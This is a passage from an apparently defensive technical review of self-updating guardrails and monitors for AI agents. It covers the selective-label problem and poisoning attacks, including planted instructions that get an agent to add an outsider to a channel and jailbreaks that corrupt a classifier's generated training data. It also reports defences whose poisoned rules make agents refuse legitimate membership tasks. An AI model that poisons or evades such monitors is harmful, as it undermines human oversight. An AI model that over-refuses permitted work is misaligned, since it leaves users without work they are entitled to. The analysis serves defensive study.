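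2. **Generation.** Language models write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new category of harm, all the harmless examples are hard negatives on the same subject, so the guardrail cannot succeed just by recognising the topic.
3. **Validation.** Another agent checks the format and labels and returns faulty examples for repair. The current guardrail then judges each example eight times. The system keeps every example that the guardrail ever gets wrong or is unsure about, and a sample of the easy ones.
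4. **Retraining.** The system trains a fresh model on the retained examples from this round and all earlier ones. It deploys the model if the F1 score reaches 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one. A near miss gets a further round of training, and a worse result sends the process back to generation. After a second failure, people take over.

An out-of-date guardrail usually makes most of its mistakes in one direction, either missing harmful requests or flagging harmless ones. Sangfor's original model caught only 43% of harmful requests for help with gambling. On requests phrased as role play, it caught 97% of harmful ones but also flagged 67% of harmless ones. Training only on the mistakes would push the model too far the other way, so in the third step the system adds more easy examples of the kind it already handles well. After the updates,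 recall was 98% or 99% on both tests and the false-positive rate was below 2%.

A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the model needs the further training, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff needed 40 to 90 hours for the same threats. In two months, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, all except an attack in a language for which the models that write the examples had too little data. The guardrail's scores on six general benchmarks ended within about three points of where they had started, so it had gained the new skills without forgetting old ones.

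The 16 hours exclude the time before anyone notices a threat. If a threat circulates for ten days before a customer reports it, reducing the repair from 90 hours to 16 shortens the total exposure by only 22%. Detecting the threat earlier would then reduce exposure more than automating more of the repair.

Ming and colleagues could let the system start a round of updates by itself, but they require a human to confirm each round, partly because this makes the updates harder to corrupt.

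### Updating without human confirmation

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested a more automatic design, also for chat prompts. Their guardrail measures how far a prompt lies from the safe and unsafe examples it has already learned from. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the guardrail updates a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. In simulated waves of new attacks, it reached its best performance on each after a median of two updates, and its F1 score on familiar prompts stayed around 85%. Retraining all the weights reduced that score to 80%.

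The experiment's updates used only prompts that the detector had correctly identified as new attacks. In real use, people also write strange but harmless prompts, which the detector can flag by mistake. The published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were a new attack, only about 3% of the flagged prompts would be attacks. A system that labelled every flagged prompt as harmful would therefore train mostly on mislabelled prompts, even if nobody was trying to corrupt it.

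The trigger can also fail to fire. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on two new kinds of misinformation whose wording looked ordinary. The trigger did not fire, so the guardrail never adapted, and its F1 scores were 19% and 70%, against 99% for SESG on both. This comparison comes from SESG's developers, but the failure follows from AdaptiveGuard's design, because the trigger responds to unusual prompts and a harmful prompt can look ordinary.

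### Learning only from flagged sessions

Monitors for agents have the same problem if reviewers examine only sessions that raise an alarm. In the fleet, reviewers would see 80 harmful sessions and 999 harmless ones each day, but not the 20 harmful sessions that the monitor missed. The monitor's recall would appear to be 100%, because reviewers would know only about the harmful sessions it caught. Researchers call this the selective-label problem, because the monitor's decisions determine which sessions get labels.

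Retraining on these labels can reduce false alarms, since reviewers identify hundreds of false alarms a day, but it gives the monitor no examples of the attacks it misses completely. Suppose attackers use a new method 100 times a day. If the monitor flags none of these sessions, reviewers never get an example, whereas flagging 5% would give them five a day, which could be enough for an update within a week.

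The direct remedy is to review some sessions that did not raise an alarm. About one in 5,000 of these sessions in the fleet is harmful, so if the company reviewed 100 at random each day, it would find one missed attack roughly every seven weeks, at a cost of about $49,000 for each attack found.

Reviewing the sessions that score just below the threshold could find missed attacks with far fewer reviews. If half of the 20 missed attacks were among the 5,000 highest-scoring sessions without alarms, one review in 500 would find one. The company can still estimate how many attacks it misses if it chooses sessions at random within each score range and weights them by the share it reviews, so that when it reviews one in 50 sessions in a range, each attack it finds there counts as 50. It should still review some low-scoring sessions, because the monitor may give a new kind of attack a low score.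 Reports from users and customers provide more examples, but only of harm that people can see.

Adding every session without an alarm to the training data as an example of normal behaviour would include the 20 attacks missed each day. The damage depends on how the monitor uses those examples. Naagarajan and Streif mixed failed runs into their reference set of successful ones. When failures made up 30% of the set, the AUROC of the detector based on internal activations was almost unchanged (0.849, against 0.842 with a clean set), probably because most steps in a failed run are still normal. The text-based detector fell from 0.857 to 0.753. The failures in this test were selected at random, but an attacker would choose the most damaging examples.

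## How poisoned updates make a monitor block legitimate work

Poisoning means influencing the data from which a monitor learns so that the updated monitor makes errors the attacker wants. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) distinguish integrity attacks, which cause misses that let harmful activity through, from availability attacks, which cause false alarms that lead the system to block harmless activity. For example, a dishonest merchant might want an intrusion detector to block customers' visits to a competitor's online shop.

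Attackers can often cause false alarms more easily than misses. Many self-updating monitors learn mainly from attacks, and anyone can supply an attack. The attacker only has to control what else the episode contains, because the monitor may learn to associate those other features with harm. The labels can stay correct, since the episode really is harmful. Causing misses through correctly labelled attacks is harder, though researchers have done that too.

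### Five steps of an update

Suppose planted instructions in a message lead an agent to add an outsider to a private chat channel. A monitor learns from this episode in five steps, and a different error can enter at each.

1. The write gate admits the episode, meaning that it lets the episode change the monitor. It may admit something an attacker arranged, or a harmless session that only looked suspicious.
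2. A person or a model labels the episode. The label "harmful" is correct here, but the same labeller might also apply it to an invitation that the user wanted.
3. The system generalises the episode into a rule or a set of training examples. A good rule would tell the agent to ignore membership changes that come from a message it has read. A rule against all membership changes would also stop this attack, but it would block ordinary work.
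4. The system stores the result. A bad rule can then last a long time, because a request that the agent refuses never gets the chance to turn out harmless.
5. The monitor applies what it has stored to new sessions. It may retrieve a rule for a case that the rule does not cover, or read a well-written rule too strictly.

### Worm signatures and spam filters

Security researchers encountered this problem in the 2000s, in systems that automatically wrote signatures for worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer. The signatures were known to often miss worms that changed form. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, described a potentially more serious weakness. In what they called an allergy attack, an attacker could manipulate the signature generator into blocking legitimate use of the network it was protecting.

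Barreno and colleagues describe such an attack on a system called Autograph. Autograph looked for computers that behaved as if they were infected, especially by scanning the network, and wrote rules to block traffic similar to theirs. A hostile computer could get itself flagged as infected and then send traffic resembling legitimate requests to some service, and Autograph's new rules would block that service's real users. Autograph correctly identified the computer as hostile but wrongly treated everything it sent as typical of an attack.

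Two years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, measured a similar effect on SpamBayes, a popular filter that learns from labelled mail. They assumed an organisation regularly retrains the filter on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can send messages but cannot choose their labels, so every attack message enters the training data correctly labelled as spam.

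SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

score = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines the scores of the most informative words in a message into one score. By default, it treats a message as spam if that score is above 0.9, as legitimate if it is 0.15 or lower, and as "unsure" if it is in between.

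Most words are rare in any collection of mail, so a hundred attack messages can outweigh all the earlier evidence about a word. In an invented example, the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in five of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09, which strongly suggests legitimate mail. If 101 attack messages containing the word are then added to the spam, its score rises to 0.68.

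The attack messages in the study contained a very large vocabulary of ordinary words. When they made up 1% of a training set of 10,000 messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the messages were extremely long. When they made up 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

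Nelson and colleagues also tested a narrower attack, which a company might use to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. They chose 20 legitimate messages as targets and assumed that the attacker could guess some of the words in each. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the words guessed correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. This kind of attack is harder to notice because it doesn't have to affect anyone's other mail.

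### How one attack taught a defence to refuse ordinary requests

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes SED, a defence for AI agents that also writes its own rules from the attacks it observes. A language model judges each session after it ends. If the judge finds harm, a language model writes short policies that state when they apply, what to look for and how to respond. SED arranges these policies in a tree, with general rules above specific ones. Before each new task, it retrieves up to three policies that resemble the user's request, together with the general rules above them, and adds them to the agent's instructions. The agent then decides what to refuse, so a false alarm in SED means that the agent declines legitimate work.

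SED's original tests did not include attacks designed to teach it a bad rule. In those tests, it seemed to protect agents while barely affecting their ordinary work. On AgentDojo, where agents carry out tasks in simulated workplaces, SED cut the success rate of planted instructions from 49% to 0.42% for one open model. The agent completed 89.7% of ordinary tasks with or without it.

Noor and Jiang (2026) tried this in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*. They also made the write gate, which decides which episodes SED can learn from, more realistic. The released code for the AgentDojo test used the benchmark's own security checker as the gate, but no company has such an answer key for its real sessions, so they used SED's judge instead.

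The researchers used the poisoned episode from the example above, in which planted instructions lead an agent to add an outsider to a private channel. The judge correctly found the session harmful, and SED learned from it. The researchers then froze SED's memory and gave the agent five legitimate tasks that involved invitations or channel membership. They repeated the whole procedure ten times.

The agent completed all 50 legitimate tasks without the poisoned episode, but 18 with it. It still completed every unrelated task, and the original attack failed in all 60 attempts. The unpoisoned memory also contained a lesson from an ordinary attack, so the refusals came specifically from what SED had learned about membership changes.

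The size of the effect is uncertain. The agent completed 36% of the legitimate tasks in the first ten poisoned runs and 52% in the second ten. The five tasks in each run share one learned memory, so the 50 attempts in each batch provide less information than 50 independent tests would. It is much clearer that the effect exists, since the agent failed at least one legitimate task in all 20 poisoned runs and in none of the ten clean runs.

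One episode was enough to create the rule, and further episodes of the same kind did not broaden it. The rule stayed in memory through later harmless sessions, but its effect weakened. The agent then completed roughly 60% to 65% of the legitimate tasks, though requests to add several people at once remained a problem.

A failure this narrow could be hard to see in a company's overall figures. Suppose 2,000 of the fleet's 100,000 daily sessions involve legitimate membership changes, and a poisoned rule blocks 64% of them, the share of tasks that failed in the first batch. The monitor would then block 1,280 legitimate sessions a day because of the rule, but the false-positive rate for the whole fleet would rise only from 1% to about 2.3%. A test set without membership requests would show no change.

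### Where the SED attack stops working

Noor and Jiang tested one defence, mostly on one kind of task in one simulated workplace, and used the same model throughout to judge sessions and write rules. A different model might write narrower rules. A second agent model, gpt-oss-120b, also began to refuse legitimate tasks, but the results varied more because SED sometimes wrote a suitably narrow policy.

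The attack also requires the agent to follow the planted instructions, because otherwise SED has no harmful session to learn from. The two vulnerable models followed them in six to eight of eight trials in each setting. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 never did, and a recent DeepSeek model also resisted. A company that uses one of these three models may face little risk from this attack.

But such a company also needs SED less. Le and colleagues left Kimi K3 and an earlier GLM model out of their main comparison because fixed attacks so rarely succeeded against them. The agents that gain the most from learning about successful attacks are therefore also the most exposed to poisoning through those attacks. Resisting eight trials is also weak reassurance when a single success is enough. If planted instructions worked 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

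The other steps of the update were harder to corrupt. Noor and Jiang put false reports of harmful actions into the data that the agent read, to test whether SED's judge would label a harmless session as harmful. It never did in ten tests, apparently because it judged the agent's actions and not the reports in the data. With only ten tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Four other attempts to corrupt the rules, the memory or the judge also failed.

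The agent was less reliable at applying SED's policy. In some runs, the policy correctly distinguished the user's requests from requests in untrusted content, but the agent still refused legitimate tasks that resembled the attack. Checking a new rule's text would not catch this problem, because the text is correct.

### Poisoning a retrained classifier

Rapid Response updates a classifier's weights instead of a list of rules. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. When someone finds one that the classifier misses, a language model writes several variants of it. The maintainers then retrain the classifier on these variants and on ordinary requests. According to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic uses this method in safeguards for its models.

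The method assumes that whatever the language model produces from a jailbreak is also a jailbreak. Huang and colleagues broke that assumption by submitting real jailbreaks that also influenced the model writing the variants. Some of the variants were harmless requests containing a feature the attacker had chosen, such as a format or a subject. These entered the training data labelled as unsafe, and the classifier learned to treat the feature as a sign of danger. Much as with Autograph, a correct judgement about the source led to wrong labels for text derived from it.

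The training set had 6,000 examples, half of them jailbreak variants and half ordinary chat requests. Poisoning 1% of it required submitting about 18 jailbreaks, because each produced around three training examples. The table shows results at 1% poisoning.

| Harmless requests the attack targeted | Share flagged | Comparison | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | Questions in four other formats | 0% to 23% |
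| Questions in JSON, a data format | 100% | Questions in four other formats | 0.1% to 8% |
| Questions in plain text | 91% | Questions in four other formats | 0% to 2% |
| Questions on one of five subjects | 78% on average | Questions on other subjects | 4.7% on average |

Without poisoning, the classifier flagged almost none of the questions in any format. The poisoned classifiers also flagged 85% to 100% of questions in the targeted format from a different, harder collection, so they had learned to react to the format rather than particular questions. The share flagged ranged by subject from 47% for school biology to 98% for professional law. Another version of the attack targeted the product name ChatGPT, and the classifier flagged at least 95% of harmless requests that mentioned it.

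Attacking all requests at once was harder. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the classifier flagged 39% to 50% of harmless requests in four general collections, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% for the clean version. The study's introduction gives a higher maximum of 88% at 1% poisoning. An attack aimed at coding requests made the classifier flag every task from a software benchmark but no general chat requests.

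The usual tests of an update could miss a narrow attack. Huang and colleagues trained each classifier until it reached at least 90% accuracy on held-out examples of every type of jailbreak. A maintainer would want a similar check after adding a new type of jailbreak to the training data, but that check doesn't measure false alarms on legal questions or JSON files.

These results come from a classifier for chat prompts in a reconstruction of Rapid Response, not from a deployed system or a monitor for agents. The strongest attacks required the model that wrote the variants to obey instructions hidden in its input, and they failed when that model was trained to resist such instructions. Still, the same weakness could affect any agent monitor trained on many examples that a language model generated from one incident. Sangfor's SESG also generates its training examples with language models, although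 people confirm each round.

### A smaller effect in a memory of paired examples

Poisoning does not always have such a large effect. MEMBRANE is a guard whose memory pairs the conditions for blocking an attack with the conditions for allowing a similar harmless request. In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the guard against an attacker who controls the feedback it learns from but cannot write directly to its memory.

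When 10% of the updates were poisoned feedback meant to cause refusals, the guard's refusal rate on harmless requests did not change. At 20%, it rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. In a separate test of poisoning meant to make the guard miss attacks, the attack success rate rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%. The published percentages are all consistent with a test of 240 requests. If the test was that size, 2.1% and 2.5% differ by one request.

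The poison had little influence partly because the guard rarely used it. In the refusal test, poisoned entries came up in only 7.5% of retrievals at the higher level, and a relevance check removed about a third of those. An attacker who could write directly to the memory raised false refusals much more, to 32.1%, but the success rate of attacks was still no more than 2.5%.

The rise of 4.6 percentage points is not directly comparable with the 64% of membership tasks that failed under SED, because Choi and colleagues measured refusals across a broad set of harmless requests, whereas Noor and Jiang measured them on tasks closely related to the poisoned episode. A small average increase can hide severe failures for a few users. For example, if a poisoned rule blocked 64% of one kind of request and that kind made up 7% of a test set, the overall refusal rate would rise by about 4.5 points.

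### Over-restriction with no attacker

A monitor's own labelling errors can also lead it to block legitimate work. Noor and Jiang found that SED's judge sometimes labelled harmless but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding a colleague from the same company or summarising a restricted channel for someone entitled to read it. SED then wrote policies against these actions. The researchers did not measure how often this happens, and the clean runs in their main experiment showed no sign of it, so the finding shows only that the problem is possible.

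Base rates suggest this could be common, as they did for AdaptiveGuard. If the fleet's monitor served as the write gate, 93% of its lessons would come from harmless sessions, and the two-stage version would still draw 58% from them. Many of these lessons would probably repeat each other or be too specific to matter, but ordinary false alarms would supply hundreds of misleading episodes, whereas an attacker has to work to get even one into the data.

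A write gate should have higher precision than an alarm that leads to a single block. Suppose a needless block costs $1, acting correctly averts $1,000, and handling costs nothing. A single block per alarm breaks even when about 0.1% of alarms are true. Now suppose a rule learned from a false alarm blocks ten legitimate sessions a day for 30 days before anyone removes it. The mistake costs $300, and the break-even precision rises to 23%. A correct rule also keeps helping if the attack returns, but when harm is rare, the monitor will apply most rules to far more legitimate requests than attacks.

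Even correct learning can make a guard more restrictive. Choi and colleagues let MEMBRANE learn from 12 streams of requests, each containing a type of attack new to it. False refusals rose on 11 of the 12, although there was no poisoning. The largest rise was on agent tasks with persuasive wording, where refusals of harmless tasks rose from 5.1% to 17.0%, while the share of harmful tasks the guard let through fell from 73.9% to 34.5%.

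That was a good trade-off in the experiment, where half of all requests were harmful. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the guard would refuse about 300 more harmless requests for each additional attack it stopped. Choi and colleagues point out that these guards started with very little preparation and ended up refusing about as often as fully prepared ones. This makes a steady climb in refusals seem less likely, but the final rate may still be too high for some companies.

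### How blocked work leads to missed attacks

An attack that causes only false alarms can still weaken security when people respond by turning the monitor off or making it less strict. Nelson and colleagues expected that users would turn off a spam filter that hid enough of their legitimate mail, and would then receive the spam too. Huang and colleagues warn that a high false-positive rate may force maintainers to loosen the threshold, which lets more jailbreaks through.

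Raising the alarm threshold is a particularly poor response to targeted poisoning. With the 1,280 extra blocks from the membership rule, the fleet's monitor raises about 2,340 alarms a day, of which 80 are true. Suppose the company switches to the higher threshold from the earlier example, which keeps 60 of the 80 true alarms. If the poisoned rule gives membership requests very high scores, all 1,280 needless blocks remain. The company loses a quarter of its true alarms, and precision rises only from 3.4% to 3.8%.

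Switching the monitor off can even be cheaper than keeping it on. If blocking a harmful action averts $700 in losses, the fleet's 80 true alarms avert $56,000 a day. At $1 each, the 1,280 extra blocks cost only $1,280 a day. But if each one costs $50, because a customer cannot give a new employee access to a project, they cost $64,000 a day, which is more than the monitor saves. An attacker who wants the monitor gone can therefore succeed by making it too expensive for its owner to keep.

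Removing just the bad rule is much better, but it can bring back the original vulnerability. With no learned policies, the agent in Noor and Jiang's experiment completed every legitimate task, but the planted instructions also succeeded in all six trials. The company needs a narrower rule, and writing one requires someone who can work out why the agent is refusing. With SED or MEMBRANE, that person can read the stored text and find the entry responsible. A retrained classifier has no such entry to edit, so its maintainers would have to trace the problem to a few dozen examples among thousands and train it again.

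## Limiting what an attacker can change through updates

In experiments, researchers have also made retrained classifiers miss attacks. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) treat this as an established risk for malware classifiers. A company that wants its monitor to keep learning therefore has to limit how much an attacker can change the monitor through the data. Some learning methods set a limit that holds whatever the attacker sends, and checking individual updates can stop many of the remaining bad ones.

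### How far an attacker can move a centre

One of the simplest models of normal behaviour has a centre and a radius. The detector turns each session into a point and raises an alarm if the point is more than one radius from the centre. To keep up with drift, it sets the centre to a running average of the points it accepts as normal, giving each new point a weight of 1/n. An attacker who supplies some of the points may be able to move the centre until a harmful session falls within the radius.

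Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, worked out how far the centre can move. Let ν be the attacker's share of the incoming data, and let D be the distance the centre has moved in the attacker's chosen direction, measured in radii. An accepted point is never more than one radius from the current centre, so each of the attacker's points moves the centre by at most 1/n of a radius. The harmless points still have their average at the original centre, so each of them pulls the centre back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected shift never exceeds

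D = ν / (1 − ν)

however long the attack lasts.

An attacker who supplies 10% of the data can move the centre by at most 0.11 radii. With n = 1,000, the centre could move 0.066 radii over the first 1,000 sessions and 0.110 by the 5,000th, after which it would almost stop. To hide a harmful session 0.2 radii outside the boundary, the attacker would need to supply at least 0.2/1.2 of the data, or about 17%.

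An attacker who supplies all the data faces no such limit and can move the centre by one radius every n points. The centre is harder to move if the detector never discards old data. With 1,000 initial points, shifting it by three radii then takes at least 19,000 attack points instead of 3,000, but the detector also adapts very slowly to genuine drift.

Kloft and Laskov tested the formula on real web traffic and 20 known exploits. The exploits lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the boundary, and according to the formula, an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15% of the traffic to hide them. For one exploit, the predicted minimum share was 15.2%. In a simulation, the attack failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

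The formula assumes that the detector accepts every harmless point. In practice, as the centre moves, the detector starts to reject harmless points on the far side, which increases the attacker's share of the accepted data. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, therefore add a safeguard that restores an earlier safe state whenever the detector rejects more than a share α of harmless points. The limit then becomes

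D = (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν at 5% and α at 1%, this is 0.063 radii, compared with 0.053 in the simpler model. To measure the rejection rate, the company needs a supply of sessions it knows to be harmless.

An attacker's share of the data has to be measured separately for each centre. Suppose the fleet's monitor has 150 centres, like Zhang and colleagues' detector, and updates each one with about 670 sessions a day. An attacker who adds 670 sessions a day supplies less than 1% of the fleet's data. But if those sessions all go to one centre, they make up half of its data, and the limit rises to a whole radius.

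### Statistics that resist extreme examples

A single extreme value can change a mean by any amount. Suppose five sessions have 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 tool calls, which gives a mean and a median of 10. If an attacker adds a session with 1,000 calls, the mean jumps to 175 but the median only rises to 10.5. Among measures of spread, the standard deviation rises from 1.4 to 369, while the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median, only rises from 1 to 1.5.

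*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) used this property to protect a detector of unusual traffic on large networks. The original detector learned the main patterns of variation in normal traffic and flagged traffic that did not fit them. It measured variation by variance, the square of the standard deviation, so an attacker could distort the patterns with moderate amounts of extra traffic. ANTIDOTE instead finds patterns using the median absolute deviation, and sets its alarm threshold with a distribution that allows for more extreme values.

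With moderate poisoning, the original detector performed almost as poorly as random guessing, while ANTIDOTE's performance changed little. The two had nearly the same error rates without poisoning.

Robust statistics have limits. A median gives no protection once attackers supply more than half the data. It can also be slow to reflect legitimate changes, since the first sessions with a new tool may look as extreme as poisoned ones. A median would not have helped SED, the defence that learned to refuse membership changes, because SED learned that bad rule from a single real attack with a correct label.

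### Mistakes that no learner can avoid

Even the best possible learning method makes some mistakes when an attacker chooses its examples. Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved this for systems that learn attack signatures in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*. In their model, the true signature consists of n patterns that must all be present. The attacker hides each one in a set of r patterns that look equally plausible to the learner, so there are rⁿ possible signatures.

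The attacker can choose examples that split the remaining possible signatures evenly, with half giving one label and half the other. Whatever the learner predicts, the opposite label can be correct, and learning the correct label rules out only half of those signatures. An attacker can therefore force any deterministic learner to make at least n log₂ r mistakes, where n is the number of patterns and r is the number of candidates for each, even if every label is correct. With five patterns and 16 candidates for each, there are about a million possible signatures, and the attacker can force at least 20 mistakes. A learner that makes random choices can still expect at least half as many.

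Venkataraman and colleagues also show that requiring zero errors of one kind makes the other kind much more common. The figures below are for the same example.

| Requirement | Mistakes an attacker can force |
|---|---|
| None | At least 20 of either kind |
| No false alarms | At least 75 misses |
| No misses | At least 1,048,575 false alarms |

A learner that must never miss an attack has to flag anything that matches any signature it has not yet ruled out. Each false alarm may rule out only one of these signatures. The learner learns much more from a real attack, because the attack must contain the true signature.

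Despite the lower limit on mistakes, a known algorithm would find the right signature in this example after making roughly 32. Attacks that share little with normal traffic are easier to learn. If only half of the signature's patterns ever appear together in normal traffic, the minimum for a common class of learners falls from 20 mistakes to four. Attacks on AI agents may be harder to learn because they often use the same tools as ordinary work. The count of mistakes also restarts whenever attackers switch to an attack that needs a new signature.

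### Occasional and persistent poisoning

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study when a model that learns from a long series of datasets will still end up with the right answer if an attacker poisons some of them. They focus on training methods that penalise large changes from the previous weights.

| Datasets the attacker poisons | What the attacker adds | Can the error be sure to shrink towards zero? |
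|---|---|---|
| A constant share | A limited change that shifts the data's average | No |
| A constant share | Unlimited noise | No |
| A fixed number | A change of any size | Yes, with suitable checks |
| A constant share | Limited noise that leaves the average unchanged | Yes |

The negative results mean that no method of this type works in every case. If an attacker keeps shifting the data, the model cannot distinguish the attack from a genuine change, and a penalty strong enough to resist the attack also prevents the model from learning genuine changes. This is consistent with Kloft and Laskov's formula, in which an attacker with a constant share of the data can permanently displace the centre by a limited amount.

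For occasional poisoning, Hu and Duan propose a check that compares the two latest updates in a way that removes the influence of earlier ones. If the comparison looks abnormal, the system discards both updates, because the check cannot identify which one was bad. The guaranteed limit on the remaining error is proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned datasets and T is the total number, so doubling K quadruples the limit.

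In tests on image classifiers trained on 100 datasets in sequence, ten of which were poisoned, the check detected every attack. In the experiment with a pretrained model, accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained without poisoning. Accuracy alone would have been a poor warning sign, because it stayed fairly stable even when the attacks went undetected.

The proof of the K²/T limit assumes a linear model and a task that never changes. The task of monitoring AI agents does drift, so the same check would probably discard some legitimate updates too. For a company, the theory is mainly a reason to prevent any one party from contributing to every update.

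### Caps on each source

Capping how many examples any one source can contribute directly limits ν. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes such caps in a system Uber uses to check messages to and from its customer-facing agents. The system also removes duplicates and groups variants from the same attack campaign, so they cannot appear both in the examples that motivate a change and in those that test it.

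Suppose the fleet's monitor trains on 10,000 sessions, with at most 100 from any customer. One malicious customer can supply at most 1% of the data and shift a single centre by at most about 0.01 radii. An attacker with 20 accounts could supply 20% and shift the centre by up to 0.25 radii, so the cap works only if accounts are hard to create.

The cap also limits honest customers. A customer that runs a fifth of the fleet's sessions would supply only 1% of the training data, so the monitor might raise more false alarms on that customer's work. A cap also does not protect against an attack that needs only one example, such as the one on SED.

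### Records of where data came from

A company needs to know where each training example came from, both to apply a cap and to remove the example if its source turns out to be malicious. If a language model generates several examples from one submission, as in Rapid Response, each should be labeled with that submission's ID so that maintainers can find and delete them all together.

The record should identify the web page, message or file that the agent read as well as the customer, because planted instructions can reach an agent through an honest customer's session. Otherwise the company might cap or remove that customer's data and leave the attacker's other material in place.

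Keeping such records takes storage and can conflict with privacy. Uber's system redacts or minimises the content it keeps for debugging and deletes it after a limited period. A company could keep identifiers longer than the text, but without the text it would be harder to work out how a bad example had changed the monitor.

### Testing updates on harmless requests

Before it accepts an update, a company can run the old and new monitors on harmless requests and look for new refusals. The choice of requests matters more than their number. Suppose a poisoned rule blocks 64% of membership changes, which make up 2% of the fleet's sessions. Five test requests about membership would have a 99.4% chance of revealing the problem, if each has an independent 64% chance of refusal. If the requests were instead drawn at random from all sessions, the company would need about 400 for the same chance, or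 about 8,000 if membership changes made up only 0.1% of sessions.

Uber's system tests each proposed change on three sets of examples: clear cases with known answers, difficult attacks, and a sample of real traffic. The change must pass fixed thresholds on all three. Fixed thresholds help catch a gradual decline, which a company can miss if it compares each version only with the one before. If each update is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, performance can fall ten points over ten updates without any of them failing a test. Rubinstein and colleagues found that poisoning spread over several weeks could do as much damage as a sudden attack, with much less added data.

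An experiment by Pal and colleagues illustrates why harmful test cases alone are not enough. Their guardrail's instructions already listed permitted kinds of request. Adding a list of forbidden kinds reduced the share of bad messages it approved from 4.7% to 2.0%, but raised the share of legitimate messages it blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. If one message in 1,000 were bad, the added list would block about 1,700 more legitimate messages for each additional bad one it stopped.

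The main work in these tests is collecting and labelling good examples. The examples must stay separate from the data used for updates, or an attacker could poison both. The tests can reveal problems only with the kinds of work that the examples cover.

### Pairing harmful examples with harmless ones

A monitor is less likely to overgeneralize from an attack if it also learns from a similar harmless case. Each entry in MEMBRANE's memory describes the attack's strategy, the action it requests and the harm it aims for, along with paired conditions for blocking and allowing requests. For agents, the entry also states when the same action is safe. In an example from Choi and colleagues, an entry about weapons blocks requests for operational detail presented as fiction or research, but allows brainstorming about safety protocols.

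MEMBRANE divides each memory update among three components. One language-model component decides whether to create, change or delete an entry, and another writes the text. An ordinary program then rejects entries that have the wrong format, duplicate existing ones or exceed the memory's capacity. The program cannot check whether an entry is correct, so it would accept a bad one that passes these checks.

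On agent tasks, MEMBRANE refused 7% to 14% of harmless requests. Other guards with an adaptive memory refused 28% to 53%, and guards with fixed rules or weights refused 73% to 85%. The harmless requests closely resembled harmful ones, so all these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use.

Finding a harmless counterpart to an attack is difficult. One benchmark included none, so Choi and colleagues had to write 320. A real incident does not come with one either, so a person or a model has to write it. A model that reads the attack while writing the counterpart may be open to manipulation, as the attack on Rapid Response showed.

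### Testing a rule's breadth before storing it

Noor and Jiang tried two remedies for the over-refusal they had caused in SED. One adds a matched harmless example when SED writes a rule, following MEMBRANE's idea. The other is a write gate that tests whether a proposed rule is too broad.

1. A language model writes eight legitimate requests of the same general kind as the attack, such as adding one person or several people to a channel.
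2. A simple program checks whether the rule restricts actions such as adding or inviting people without considering who asked for them. A model also checks whether the rule would block the eight requests.
3. If either check fails, a model rewrites the rule more narrowly, up to twice.
4. The gate accepts the new version if it passes both checks and still catches the original attack. If no version does, it stores the narrowest one that still catches the attack and logs the problem.

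In ten poisoned runs, SED proposed 25 rules. Fifteen were already narrow enough, the gate narrowed nine, and one stayed too broad. The next table gives the share of legitimate membership tasks each agent completed.

| Version of SED | Nemotron agent | gpt-oss-120b agent |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no remedy | 52% | 44% |
| With a matched harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| With the breadth check | 88% | 60% |
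| Not poisoned | 100% | 100% |

Both remedies helped on both models, and the original attack still failed in all 60 attempts in every condition. But neither restored full performance. With the breadth check, the Nemotron agent still failed at least one task in half of the runs. If 2,000 of the fleet's daily sessions involved membership changes, the Nemotron agent's refusal rates would produce 960 needless refusals a day without a remedy and 240 with the breadth check.

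Neither remedy is clearly better. On Nemotron they differ by only three tasks out of 50, and on gpt-oss-120b the order reverses. The breadth check has the practical advantage that nobody has to supply the harmless example. It also succeeded in eight of ten runs on requests to add several people at once, compared with three for the single matched example.

The results of Noor and Jiang's check may be hard to reproduce for other kinds of attack, since they designed it for membership and access requests. A check for rules about payments or file deletion would need different conditions. The same model judged sessions, wrote the rules and helped to check them, so it could make the same error at more than one stage.

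Neither remedy stops the agent from applying a correct rule too cautiously. To catch that, the company would have to spend more computing power and time running the agent with the new rule on legitimate tasks before storing the rule.

SED's design helps explain why Noor and Jiang's five attempts to corrupt it directly all failed. Its rule writer summarises an incident instead of copying text from it, and SED retrieves entries by relevance, so adding many other entries did not push out a useful rule. The judge also recognised harm spread over several steps in all three cases tested, but with so few cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%.

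### Separating proposals from approval

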